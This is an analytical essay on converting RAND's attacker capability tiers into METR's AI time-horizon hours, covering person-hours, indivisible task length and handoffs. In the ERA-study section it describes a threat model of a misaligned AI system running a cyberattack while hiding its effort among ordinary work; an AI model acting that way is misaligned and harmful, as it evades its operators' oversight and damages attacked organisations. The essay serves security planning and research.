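# Converting attacker team effort into single-worker task hours

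## How attacker tiers and AI time horizons are defined

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, created operational capacity (OC) tiers to describe what attackers on computer systems can do. Each tier, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest), describes a team by its size, skill, working time and budget. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, created the time horizon to describe what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is how long one skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

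On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency is equivalent to the work of up to 100 people for a year, while a test of an AI model gives a result in hours. Security planners have good reason to want a way to convert between the two scales, so they can judge whether a model with a given number of hours can do what those 100 people do.

The answer matters because both scales already affect decisions about safeguards. RAND pairs each tier with a level of defence, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. If a time horizon of a given number of hours corresponded to a particular tier, a developer could use a test result to identify the matching defences. But RAND describes teams and METR times people working individually,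 so any conversion between the two has to come from another source.

### The five attacker tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the attacker tiers. It examines how to prevent the theft of an advanced model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

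| Tier and title | People | Skill | Duration | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | None to the target beforehand |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own cyber infrastructure, already in place | None to the target beforehand |
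| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 (a syndicate); insiders have far fewer resources | Experienced information security professionals; insiders have less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, already in place | None beforehand for outsiders; significant for insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experienced in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
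| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art, in a similar range of professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades | State resources as for OC4, plus access developed over decades |

The steps between tiers are uneven. Headcount is the same for OC1 and OC2, then rises tenfold with each tier. OC2 differs from OC1 in having a better hacker, weeks instead of days, and tools already to hand. The budget ceiling rises by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100. Only OC4 has a definite duration. For OC1 to OC3, "access" means a way into the target organisation, while for OC4 and OC5 it mostly means the use of a state's powers.

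RAND acknowledges that its tiers are a simplification, since they combine money, expertise, headcount, infrastructure and access into a single scale, while real attackers differ in each separately. The tiers mark thresholds along a continuum, and each includes the capacities of every tier below it. Their titles are only examples, and if a title conflicts with a definition, the definition applies. For example, a lone criminal with several weeks available and a personal stock of tools belongs in OC2, whether or not the crime seems opportunistic.

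Every definition opens with the same phrase, which limits the tier to operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team in question. The team therefore sets an upper limit on the operation's capability. An OC4 operation need not have 100 people, since twenty people with unusually good tools might be comparable to a team of 100. The tier does not specify how much work a task requires.

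Suppose a foreign agency assigns 100 people to attack a company for a year, and in the first week they get in with a password that an employee had left exposed. The operation is still OC4 because its resources were OC4, even though an amateur might have found the same way in. This case is plausible because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as feasible routes for attackers at every tier, including OC1.

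RAND treats an attacker's resources and an attack's difficulty separately. After defining the tiers, the 2024 team asked experts to score 38 kinds of attack from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation from each tier would be to succeed. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only basic security. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. These scores are the framework's closest measure of what an attack requires, but they measure likelihood of success rather than hours of work. Treating "100 people for a year" as the size of a task therefore adds an assumption that RAND did not make.

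The budgets need similar care, because they cover only spending on the specific operation. RAND warns that a state's marginal cost for one more attack is much lower than the full cost, since the agency has already paid for tools that it reuses. The same must be true of labour, since neither the headcount nor the duration includes the decades of work behind an OC5 attacker's infrastructure.

Unlike the other tiers, OC3 combines two very different kinds of attacker. One is a ten-person criminal syndicate. The other is a disgruntled employee, who may have little money and no special hacking skill but can already open the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group them because robust protection against either costs about the same, although the protective measures only partly overlap. This grouping makes sense for security planning, but no single amount of labour fits every attacker in OC3.

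Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the defence that should hold against the attacker tier of the same number, so an SL3 system can probably withstand syndicates or insiders. RAND's claims are weaker towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations. The 2026 report has separate sets of levels for model weights and research insights, both based on the same five attacker tiers. Because an SL4 rating is a claim about a kind of team, a test result in hours can't be used to assess it until someone converts those hours into team effort.

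### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts from self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Late in 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements and added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

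METR then times people doing the tasks. These people, known as baseliners, are paid to work in the same environment as the AI models. They earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than other baseliners, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

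METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three baseliners finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the task counts as a one-hour task. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes. The geometric mean suits data in which taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. Kwa and colleagues found that it also predicts the models' success better than the ordinary average does.

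Setting aside the failures is more debatable. Kwa and colleagues say that charting how human success rises with time spent would take many more attempts. They also argue that many people failed for reasons that do not carry over to an AI model. Some lacked the expertise, some apparently got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded those who made a quick guess and moved on to an easier task. Still, a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task is long, and the method discards it. Kwa and colleagues accept that their ratings are therefore probably too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts in a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

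After the people come the models. Each model attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's later practice), and every run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near certainty for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The values of h and β are fitted so that the curve matches the model's record as closely as possible. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, e⁰ is 1, and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the task's length adds one to its logarithm.

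Take a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. For a one-hour task, the difference of the logarithms is 1, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Human time of the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at two hours. It would fail nearly a quarter of half-hour tasks and still complete nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

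The same curve gives the 80% horizon. For p to be 0.8, the exponent must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.386. Dividing by β gives 2.31 doublings, and two hours halved 2.31 times is about 24 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50% success and about 24 minutes at 80%, so a horizon is of little use without its success rate. The factor of five is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

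### How to read a two-hour horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by the hours it takes a person. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can run unattended for two hours. A model could finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or fail after working on it all night. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the fitting procedure ignores their running time.

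The 50% is also an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a weak guide to how reliably a model will do a particular task.

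The figure also doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The hours are those a newcomer to the project would need, and in one small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues also note that none of their tasks involves working with or against anyone else, very few carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same until the model acts. An attacker on a defended company can't count on any of these conditions, and the task suite doesn't include the human intelligence and physical operations in RAND's OC4.

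METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption for AI models by estimating the relation between human time and difficulty from the data. They found that it roughly holds except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a conversion concludes that "the model needs to improve another hundredfold", the amount of progress required depends on where the model starts.

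The human times are quite noisy. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between baseliners would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error barely changed the horizons' growth rate. But a conversion from attacker tiers depends on the level of the horizons, so the stable growth rate does little to reduce the uncertainty in the conversion.

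### Person-hours, total labour and elapsed time

Much of the confusion about converting tiers into hours arises because "time" can mean three different quantities. A person-hour is one hour of work by one person. Total labour is the sum of all person-hours spent on a job. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, including any waiting.

For example, suppose two decorators start plastering a flat at nine on Monday morning and finish in six hours. They leave the plaster to dry, return at nine on Thursday, and paint for four hours. Each has worked 10 hours, so the total labour is 20 person-hours, but the elapsed time is 76 hours. If four decorators did the job and the work divided perfectly, each would work five hours and the total labour would still be 20 person-hours. They would finish only two hours earlier, because the plaster would take just as long to dry. The length of the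 job could therefore be given as five hours, ten hours, twenty hours or three days, depending on the size of the crew and whether one counts hours per worker, total labour or elapsed time.

RAND defines its tiers by headcount and elapsed time. OC4, for example, is 100 people spending a year, but the definition doesn't specify how many hours a week each person works or how much of the year is spent waiting. METR measures horizons in hours worked by a single person, so Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours rather than the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month. Neither definition includes total labour, though it is the natural quantity for converting between them. Calculating total labour from a tier requires assuming a working week, and converting it to a horizon requires assuming that many people's hours add up to one long task. The second assumption is doubtful because, under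 METR's own rule, a job that splits trivially into independent pieces is not a long task.

### Four views of the conversion

There are four main views on how to compare a team's effort with single-worker task hours. On the first, the analyst multiplies the number of people in a tier by the hours each works, and treats the product as the length of the task that an AI model must be able to complete. On the second, the analyst counts only the longest piece of work that can't be split among several workers, however much other work the attack involves. On the third, the analyst measures tasks by the time a whole team needs, or by what the work costs, instead of by single-worker hours. On the fourth, the analyst must compare effort, skill and access separately because no single number is enough.

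## First view: multiply people by working hours

The simplest way to convert a tier into hours is to multiply its headcount by the hours each person works. A full-time worker puts in roughly 2,000 hours a year, so OC4's 100 people supply about 200,000 person-hours in a year of work. On this view, an AI model matches OC4 once it can complete a task that would take one person that many hours.

Counting this way has several advantages. Managers already plan projects and price contracts in person-hours. Hours spent on different kinds of work can be added together, and people and machines can be counted in the same unit. A hundred people working for a year, 200 people working for six months, and 400 AI workers running at human speed for 500 hours each would all supply 200,000 hours. The method also works for small teams, since an hour of work by the five-person team in AI 2027's *Security Forecast*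 counts as five person-hours.

Labour is worth counting because it makes up much of the cost of an attack. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University analysed Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. She concluded that skilled labour, rather than technology, dominated the costs on both sides. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes skilled people as a bottleneck at most stages of an attack, which AI labour could relieve. It cites a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average. For one person working full-time, that is 120 hours. A planner would want to know how soon AI could supply those hours.

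AI companies already measure machine labour in hours. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by June 2026 the company's heaviest internal users of its coding agent Codex regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, using several agents at once. But an hour of running time need not equal an hour of human work. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) warns against reading this as three extra researchers, because the figure measures only how long the agents ran. Comparing agents with people also requires knowing how much human work an agent does in an hour.

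### Person-hours for each tier

For every tier except OC4, the total depends on how one reads a word like "several". With 8 working hours in a day, 40 in a week and 2,000 in a year, the totals come out as follows:

| Tier | People | Duration, and the range assumed for it | Hours per person | Total labour in person-hours | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days: 3 to 7 | 24 to 56 | 24 to 56 | 2.3 |
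| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks: 3 to 8 | 120 to 320 | 120 to 320 | 2.7 |
| OC3 (syndicate only) | 10 | Several months: 3 to 9 | 500 to 1,500 | 5,000 to 15,000 | 3 |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years: 2 to 5 | 4,000 to 10,000 | 4 million to 10 million | 2.5 |

The vague words alone change each result by a factor of two or three, which is less than two doublings on METR's scale. The tiers still don't overlap, so this vagueness doesn't affect their ranking. OC1 and OC2 come closest, as the shortest professional effort is about twice as long as the longest amateur one. Every other gap is at least thirteenfold.

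The number of hours worked per day can affect the total more than the number of days "several" is taken to mean. A hobbyist who spends two hours an evening on an attack for three days puts in 6 hours, while one who works twelve hours a day for a week puts in 84. OC4's total looks exact only because RAND wrote "a year", and it rises to 300,000 hours if the 100 people work 60-hour weeks.

RAND's budgets offer a rough check on these totals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the tier definitions, which include budget ceilings. Dividing each ceiling by the tier's hours gives $18 to $42 an hour for OC1, $31 to $83 for OC2, $67 to $200 for OC3, $50 for OC4 and $100 to $250 for OC5. Those are believable prices for skilled work, so the hours and budgets are at least not wildly inconsistent. The check is weak, though, because the definitions do not specify whether the budget has to cover salaries.

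### An estimate for the SolarWinds operation

*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023), by a fellow of the ERA Fellowship research programme, uses person-hours to work out what kind of AI system could carry out a state-scale attack. Advanced persistent threats are state-linked groups that run the largest hacking operations. The paper's main example is the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. A group linked to the Russian state hid malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product, and customers, including several US government departments, installed the updates. The attackers were testing code by October 2019, and nobody discovered the operation until December 2020.

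Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. The author suspected exaggeration, since the attackers had breached the executives' own companies, and assumed 200 instead. The operation lasted 14 months, but the 200 would not all have worked throughout, so the author allowed each of them eight full-time weeks:

200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 person-hours

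The author offers no evidence for the 200 or the eight weeks, and wanted only an order of magnitude. Even so, it is worth seeing how far the answer moves when the executives' headcount or the full 14 months goes into the same sum:

| | 8 full-time weeks each | 14 full-time months each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 64,000 | 467,000 |
| 1,000 people | 320,000 | 2.3 million |

The largest result is about 36 times the smallest. The smallest falls between OC3 and OC4, and the largest is more than half the OC5 minimum. For a real operation, uncertainty about who worked and for how long can be much larger than the uncertainty in RAND's wording.

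For high-value targets such as government departments and critical infrastructure, the author set a lower bound of 10,000 person-hours. This rests partly on a guess that building a network of 1,000 remote servers, like the one the author attributes to the Chinese group APT1, would take at least that long. The author also cites an estimate that ten highly skilled engineers would have needed two to three years to write Stuxnet, which is 40,000 to 60,000 person-hours at 2,000 hours a year each. The lower bound for a state's operation falls within the range for OC3, a ten-person criminal syndicate, so anyone who uses 10,000 hours as the typical size of a state's attack is assuming no more effort than a syndicate could make.

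### From person-hours to calendar time

The ERA study then converts labour into elapsed time with a short formula:

T = W / (N × V × F)

W is the workload in person-hours, N is the number of AI agents working at once, and V is their speed as a multiple of a human's. F is the share of their effort that goes into the attack, and T is the elapsed time in hours. The study includes F because it concerns a misaligned AI system, one pursuing a goal its operators do not want, which hides its attack among ordinary work. At F = 0.01, one action in a hundred serves the attack. A criminal who directs the agents openly could set F close to 1.

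Agents need no sleep, so T includes all 24 hours of each day. Even at human speed, an agent would complete a person's 2,000-hour working year in 83 days.

The study works through four cases with a workload of 10,000 hours. Recomputing them gives:

| Case | N | V | F | N × V × F | Published T | Recomputed T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 hours (4 days) | 10,000 hours (417 days) |
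| Example 2 | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 2,000 hours (11 weeks) | 2,000 hours (12 weeks) |
| Example 3, "strong superintelligence" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) |
| A system still in training | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 200,000 hours (23 years) | 200,000 hours (23 years) |

The published figure of 100 hours for Example 1 is too low by a factor of 100. The formula gives 100 hours only if F is 1, so the author may have left F out of the calculation. The error matters because the author treats an attack as feasible if it takes between 1 and 100 days. The published figure, about four days, is within that range, but the correct figure of 417 days is not. Example 2 is within the range at 83 days, but only with the lower-bound workload. With the 64,000 hours estimated for SolarWinds, the same agents would need 533 days.

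The formula also applies to RAND's tiers. If 100 agents all worked openly on the attack at five times human speed, they would supply the labour of OC5 in 11 to 27 months, of OC4 in 17 days, of OC3 in 10 to 30 hours, of OC2 in 14 to 38 minutes, and of OC1 in 3 to 7 minutes. The OC1 figure looks suspect because, to finish in three minutes, the agents would have to split an amateur's three days of work into 100 pieces, each taking about 15 minutes at human speed, and start them all at once.

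In 2023 the author expected models to have a speed of V = 5 about a decade later. METR already finds models several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete. The author also assumed agents with a human's general range of skills, which did not exist at the time. There has been progress on this too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The formula doesn't capture this change, because N and V determine only how fast agents do work they are already able to do.

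### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying people by hours is safe only if hours are interchangeable, workers are equally skilled, coordination takes no time, and everybody spends every hour on the goal. None of these assumptions is exactly true, and some are far from true.

The hours spent on Stuxnet were not interchangeable, because more programming would not have replaced a missing source inside the plant. Slayton attributes Stuxnet's great expense to intelligence work. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant without writing it down, so the attackers needed spies on the ground as well as hackers and nuclear engineers.

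How much someone gets done in an hour also depends on how well they know the work. Suppose OC4's 200,000 hours come from people who know their tools and target well, and newcomers would take 5 to 18 times as long, as contractors did on the software repairs that Kwa and colleagues timed. The newcomers would then need 1 million to 3.6 million hours, which nearly reaches OC5. That factor may not carry over to attacks, but there is still a mismatch, because METR's scale is closer to newcomers' hours, while an established team's hours are those of insiders.

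Differences in skill may be even larger. The author of the ERA study accepted, in the discussion under it, that an exceptional team might need only hundreds or thousands of hours for an attack that would take a weaker team hundreds of thousands. The study treats an ordinary person's hour as equal to a trained hacker's. The author admits that a system with ordinary skills would need more hours, but defends the simplification as a worst case for the defender.

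Adding up hours ignores differences in their quality. According to RAND's figures, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which takes at least 20 million person-hours, or 10,000 full-time workers. That headcount is plausible, since RAND cites the director of the FBI as implying that China alone has more than 175,000 hackers. Two to five OC5 operations would take the same 20 million hours, but pooling the labour of a hundred OC4 operations would not produce even one OC5 operation, because OC5 requires expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

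Multiplying people by working hours overstates the work an attack needs, because teams spend some of their hours coordinating and some of the calendar time waiting. The ERA paper counted only eight weeks out of 14 months for SolarWinds, which cut the estimate by a factor of seven. The method also leaves out earlier work on tools and access, which makes the result too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

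### Why labour is not task length

Even if an analyst could correct for all of this and establish that an OC4 operation takes 200,000 hours of skilled work, that figure would still be an amount of labour. The analyst would need a separate argument to treat it as the length of a task, and so as the time horizon a model needs.

If a clerk takes 12 minutes to transcribe a handwritten form, transcribing a million of them would take 200,000 person-hours, the same as OC4. A model that can reliably transcribe one form could do the whole job, given enough copies or enough time, because each form is a separate 12-minute task. A design problem that would take one engineer 2,000 hours, because every step depends on the last, involves a hundredth of the labour, but a model that manages only 12-minute tasks may make no progress on it.

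A 200,000-hour task is also far longer than any task METR could time. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years puts in 90,000 hours, so the task would take more than two careers. An OC5 operation would take between 44 and 111 careers. METR (2026) warns that speculation about horizons of even months or years is fraught, partly because its tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length need collaboration. It leaves open whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project.

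The opposite mistake is to assume that enough short-task labour is equivalent to an operation of a given tier. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million human-equivalent digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Seven million workers supply 200,000 hours in under two minutes, and the labour of an OC5 operation in roughly 35 to 85 minutes. Even 400,000 workers would need only 10 to 25 hours for OC5. These figures don't show that OpenAI could have mounted a top-priority state operation in that time, because Epoch AI limited the estimate to tasks that AI could already perform. Whether an attack consists of such tasks depends on how long its separate pieces are, which can't be determined from the total labour.

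## Second view: count only the longest task that cannot be split

METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, which rules out adding small jobs together. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, and treats a search for needles in a ten-million-word haystack the same way. Many people, or many copies of a model, could do such work in parallel, so METR doesn't regard it as long in the sense it cares about.

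METR's contrasting example is debugging a complex system. Each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what was already tried, so ten people can't split the job.

On the second view, if an operation takes 200,000 person-hours but the longest task that cannot be split takes 80, the model needs a horizon of only 80 hours.

This fits how METR's researchers think about task length. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein explains that models could already solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet often failed at everyday jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to measure the kind of difficulty those everyday jobs pose. It times people who already have the relevant expertise, so the hours don't include learning the subject. Rein's rough intuition is that a task's length is a proxy for how many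 actions it requires, though he has found actions hard to count in practice.

Expertise still affects this measure. Rein mentions a long METR task on a modified hashing algorithm that depends more on knowing the right published methods than on taking many steps. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by someone who has worked at METR, suggests that the no-splitting rule may be part of the reason, because long tasks that are hard to split often require specialised knowledge.

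The word "trivially" also matters, because METR's rule still allows tasks that people could divide with some effort. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. A one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is nearly impossible to divide. A simple browser game, about a day's work, has separate parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long project divides fairly well, and several people may finish it sooner than one. Cotra can think of few tasks that intrinsically take a year, except perhaps a mathematician's work on a single hard conjecture. If attacks resemble software projects in this respect, even a very large attack may contain no indivisible piece longer than a few weeks.

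### The longest chain in each tier

A tier's duration limits how long any one person's chain of work can be, because nobody can work on an operation for longer than it lasts. With the same working hours and the same readings of "several" as before, the limits are:

| Tier | Longest chain for one person, in hours | Longest chain with shifts around the clock, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 24 to 56 | One person only |
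| OC2 | 120 to 320 | One person only |
| OC3 (syndicate only) | 500 to 1,500 | 2,200 to 6,600 |
| OC4 | 2,000 | 8,800 |
| OC5 | 4,000 to 10,000 | 17,500 to 43,800 |

OC5 has 20 to 50 times the labour of OC4, but at most 2 to 5 times the chain, because this view ignores the tenfold difference in headcount. Rein's best guess in 2025, held with low confidence, was that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, a model would need 17 to 23 months to get from OC4's total labour to OC5's, but only four to nine months to get from OC4's chain limit to OC5's.

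Shift work is the exception. If three people take turns around the clock, a chain can grow by 24 hours a day, and OC4's limit rises from 2,000 hours to about 8,800. But no single person does all of that work, so they must be able to hand it over every eight hours.

All of these figures are upper limits, because a hundred people might spend a year on hundreds of short, unrelated jobs. But a chain that takes an experienced team 2,000 hours could count as more than 2,000 hours on METR's scale, which is closer to the hours a newcomer would need.

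### Why a long chain need not be a long task

In a dependent chain, each step must wait for the one before. An indivisible task is one that several workers can't share without losing context it needs. The two are easy to confuse because adding people speeds up neither.

If a brick wall has 50 rows and each takes an hour to lay, the rows form a chain 50 hours long, because nobody can lay a row before the one beneath it. But a different bricklayer could lay each row after a glance at the wall, so the longest task that cannot be split is one hour.

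If a chain takes L hours at human speed and the agents work V times as fast, the operation takes at least L / V hours, however many agents there are. The ERA study's formula has no such minimum, so it implied that 100 agents could do an amateur's work in three to seven minutes. If all 24 to 56 hours of that work formed one chain, agents at five times human speed would need 5 to 11 hours.

A model's horizon has to cover the longest task that cannot be split, but METR's wording doesn't fully separate that task from a chain of dependent tasks. METR's rule doesn't clearly exclude the rows of a wall, because they aren't independent pieces, and METR has also described a horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" a model can replace. The debugging example suggests counting only the indivisible task, because that job is hard to share when each worker needs to remember earlier attempts.

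A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering (SWE), proposed defining a task's length as the time T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each worked on it for only T hours. Under this definition, the wall's length is one hour. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but would cap the total labour at about 100 times the usual amount, so that a task doesn't count as short merely because a huge number of people could eventually get through it. The second view needs this measure, but METR doesn't publish it. It should nearly agree with the measure METR does publish for one-hour tasks, which can hardly be divided, but the two could differ greatly for month-long projects.

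How short T can be depends on how much each new worker has to relearn. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an extreme case that Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans tested in 2018 with the research organisation Ought. Volunteers worked on programming puzzles in ten-minute turns, each passing notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. One of the programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and spent 48 hours on them in total. They solved only four, even though their average of 72 minutes per puzzle was within the range for one person working alone. Goldhaber and Evans don't consider this a rigorous comparison. The volunteers had little practice at working this way, and their turns were spread thinly over many puzzles.

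One participant recalled that reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the full ten minutes. Participants made progress when somebody had left a clear next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. With longer turns, catching up would take a much smaller share of the time. Ten minutes of catching up uses up a ten-minute turn but less than half a percent of a 40-hour turn, and even four hours would take only a tenth of it.

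Handing over unfinished work may take a different amount of effort for AI agents than for people. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares how coding agents take over unfinished work when they get only the code and when they also get a full log, a summary or structured notes. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) separates two abilities that a successor needs: finding the relevant parts of the earlier work, and continuing from the progress already made. Greenblatt thinks that AIs are already far better than people at picking up a complicated project if its state is written down reasonably clearly. If so, AI agents could divide some work that people can't, and the longest task that a human team can't split would overstate the horizon required.

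### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people each spend 500 hours over three months on an operation. Their 5,000 hours consist of one 80-hour task and 123 tasks of 40 hours, none of which can be split. The 80-hour task and ten of the 40-hour tasks must be done one after another, which takes 480 hours. The other 113 tasks can be done at the same time as these.

On the second view, the model needs an 80-hour horizon. Multiplying people by hours would give 5,000 hours, about six doublings more, and mistaking the chain for a single task would give 480 hours.

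The chain still limits how fast the work can finish. A hundred agents working at five times human speed could supply 5,000 hours of labour in 10 hours, but they would need at least 96 hours to get through the chain, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten that.

### Planning and putting the pieces together

The example leaves out the work of dividing the operation into 124 tasks and combining the results. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that listing a job's tasks is useful for thinking about it but oversimplifies, because a job is more than the sum of its tasks. Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out might itself be a two-month task. At that ratio, the three-month example would need a month of planning, or about 167 hours. Planning would then be the longest indivisible task, and the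 required horizon would double. The horizon could be longer still if the planner has to keep revising the plan until the end.

This objection raises the second view's answer, but to at most the number of hours one planner can work during the operation. Even if a planner's entire year on an OC4 operation could not be split, the required horizon would be 2,000 hours, a hundredth of the total labour. A human attacker could also do the planning and give the models only the separate pieces.

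Planning may be divisible too. Cotra imagines AI managers that spend a working week dividing up the current goal, while all the agents keep records good enough that none of them needs the project's whole history. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that written records don't capture. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than human teams do, and she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

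Current models might manage long projects poorly. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* lists poor time and resource management among the likely causes of failure, as models often persist with a failing approach instead of changing strategy. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds some appeal in the idea that a model able to do week-long tasks could chain them into a year-long one. But this depends on success at real week-long tasks, which may be much harder than those in METR's suite.

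### When every piece has to succeed

If an operation has k pieces that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with chance p, the whole operation succeeds with chance p^k. For ten pieces, that is about 35% when p is 90% and about one in a thousand when p is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used this reasoning to explain why a model that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, and dividing the work differently doesn't change the result.

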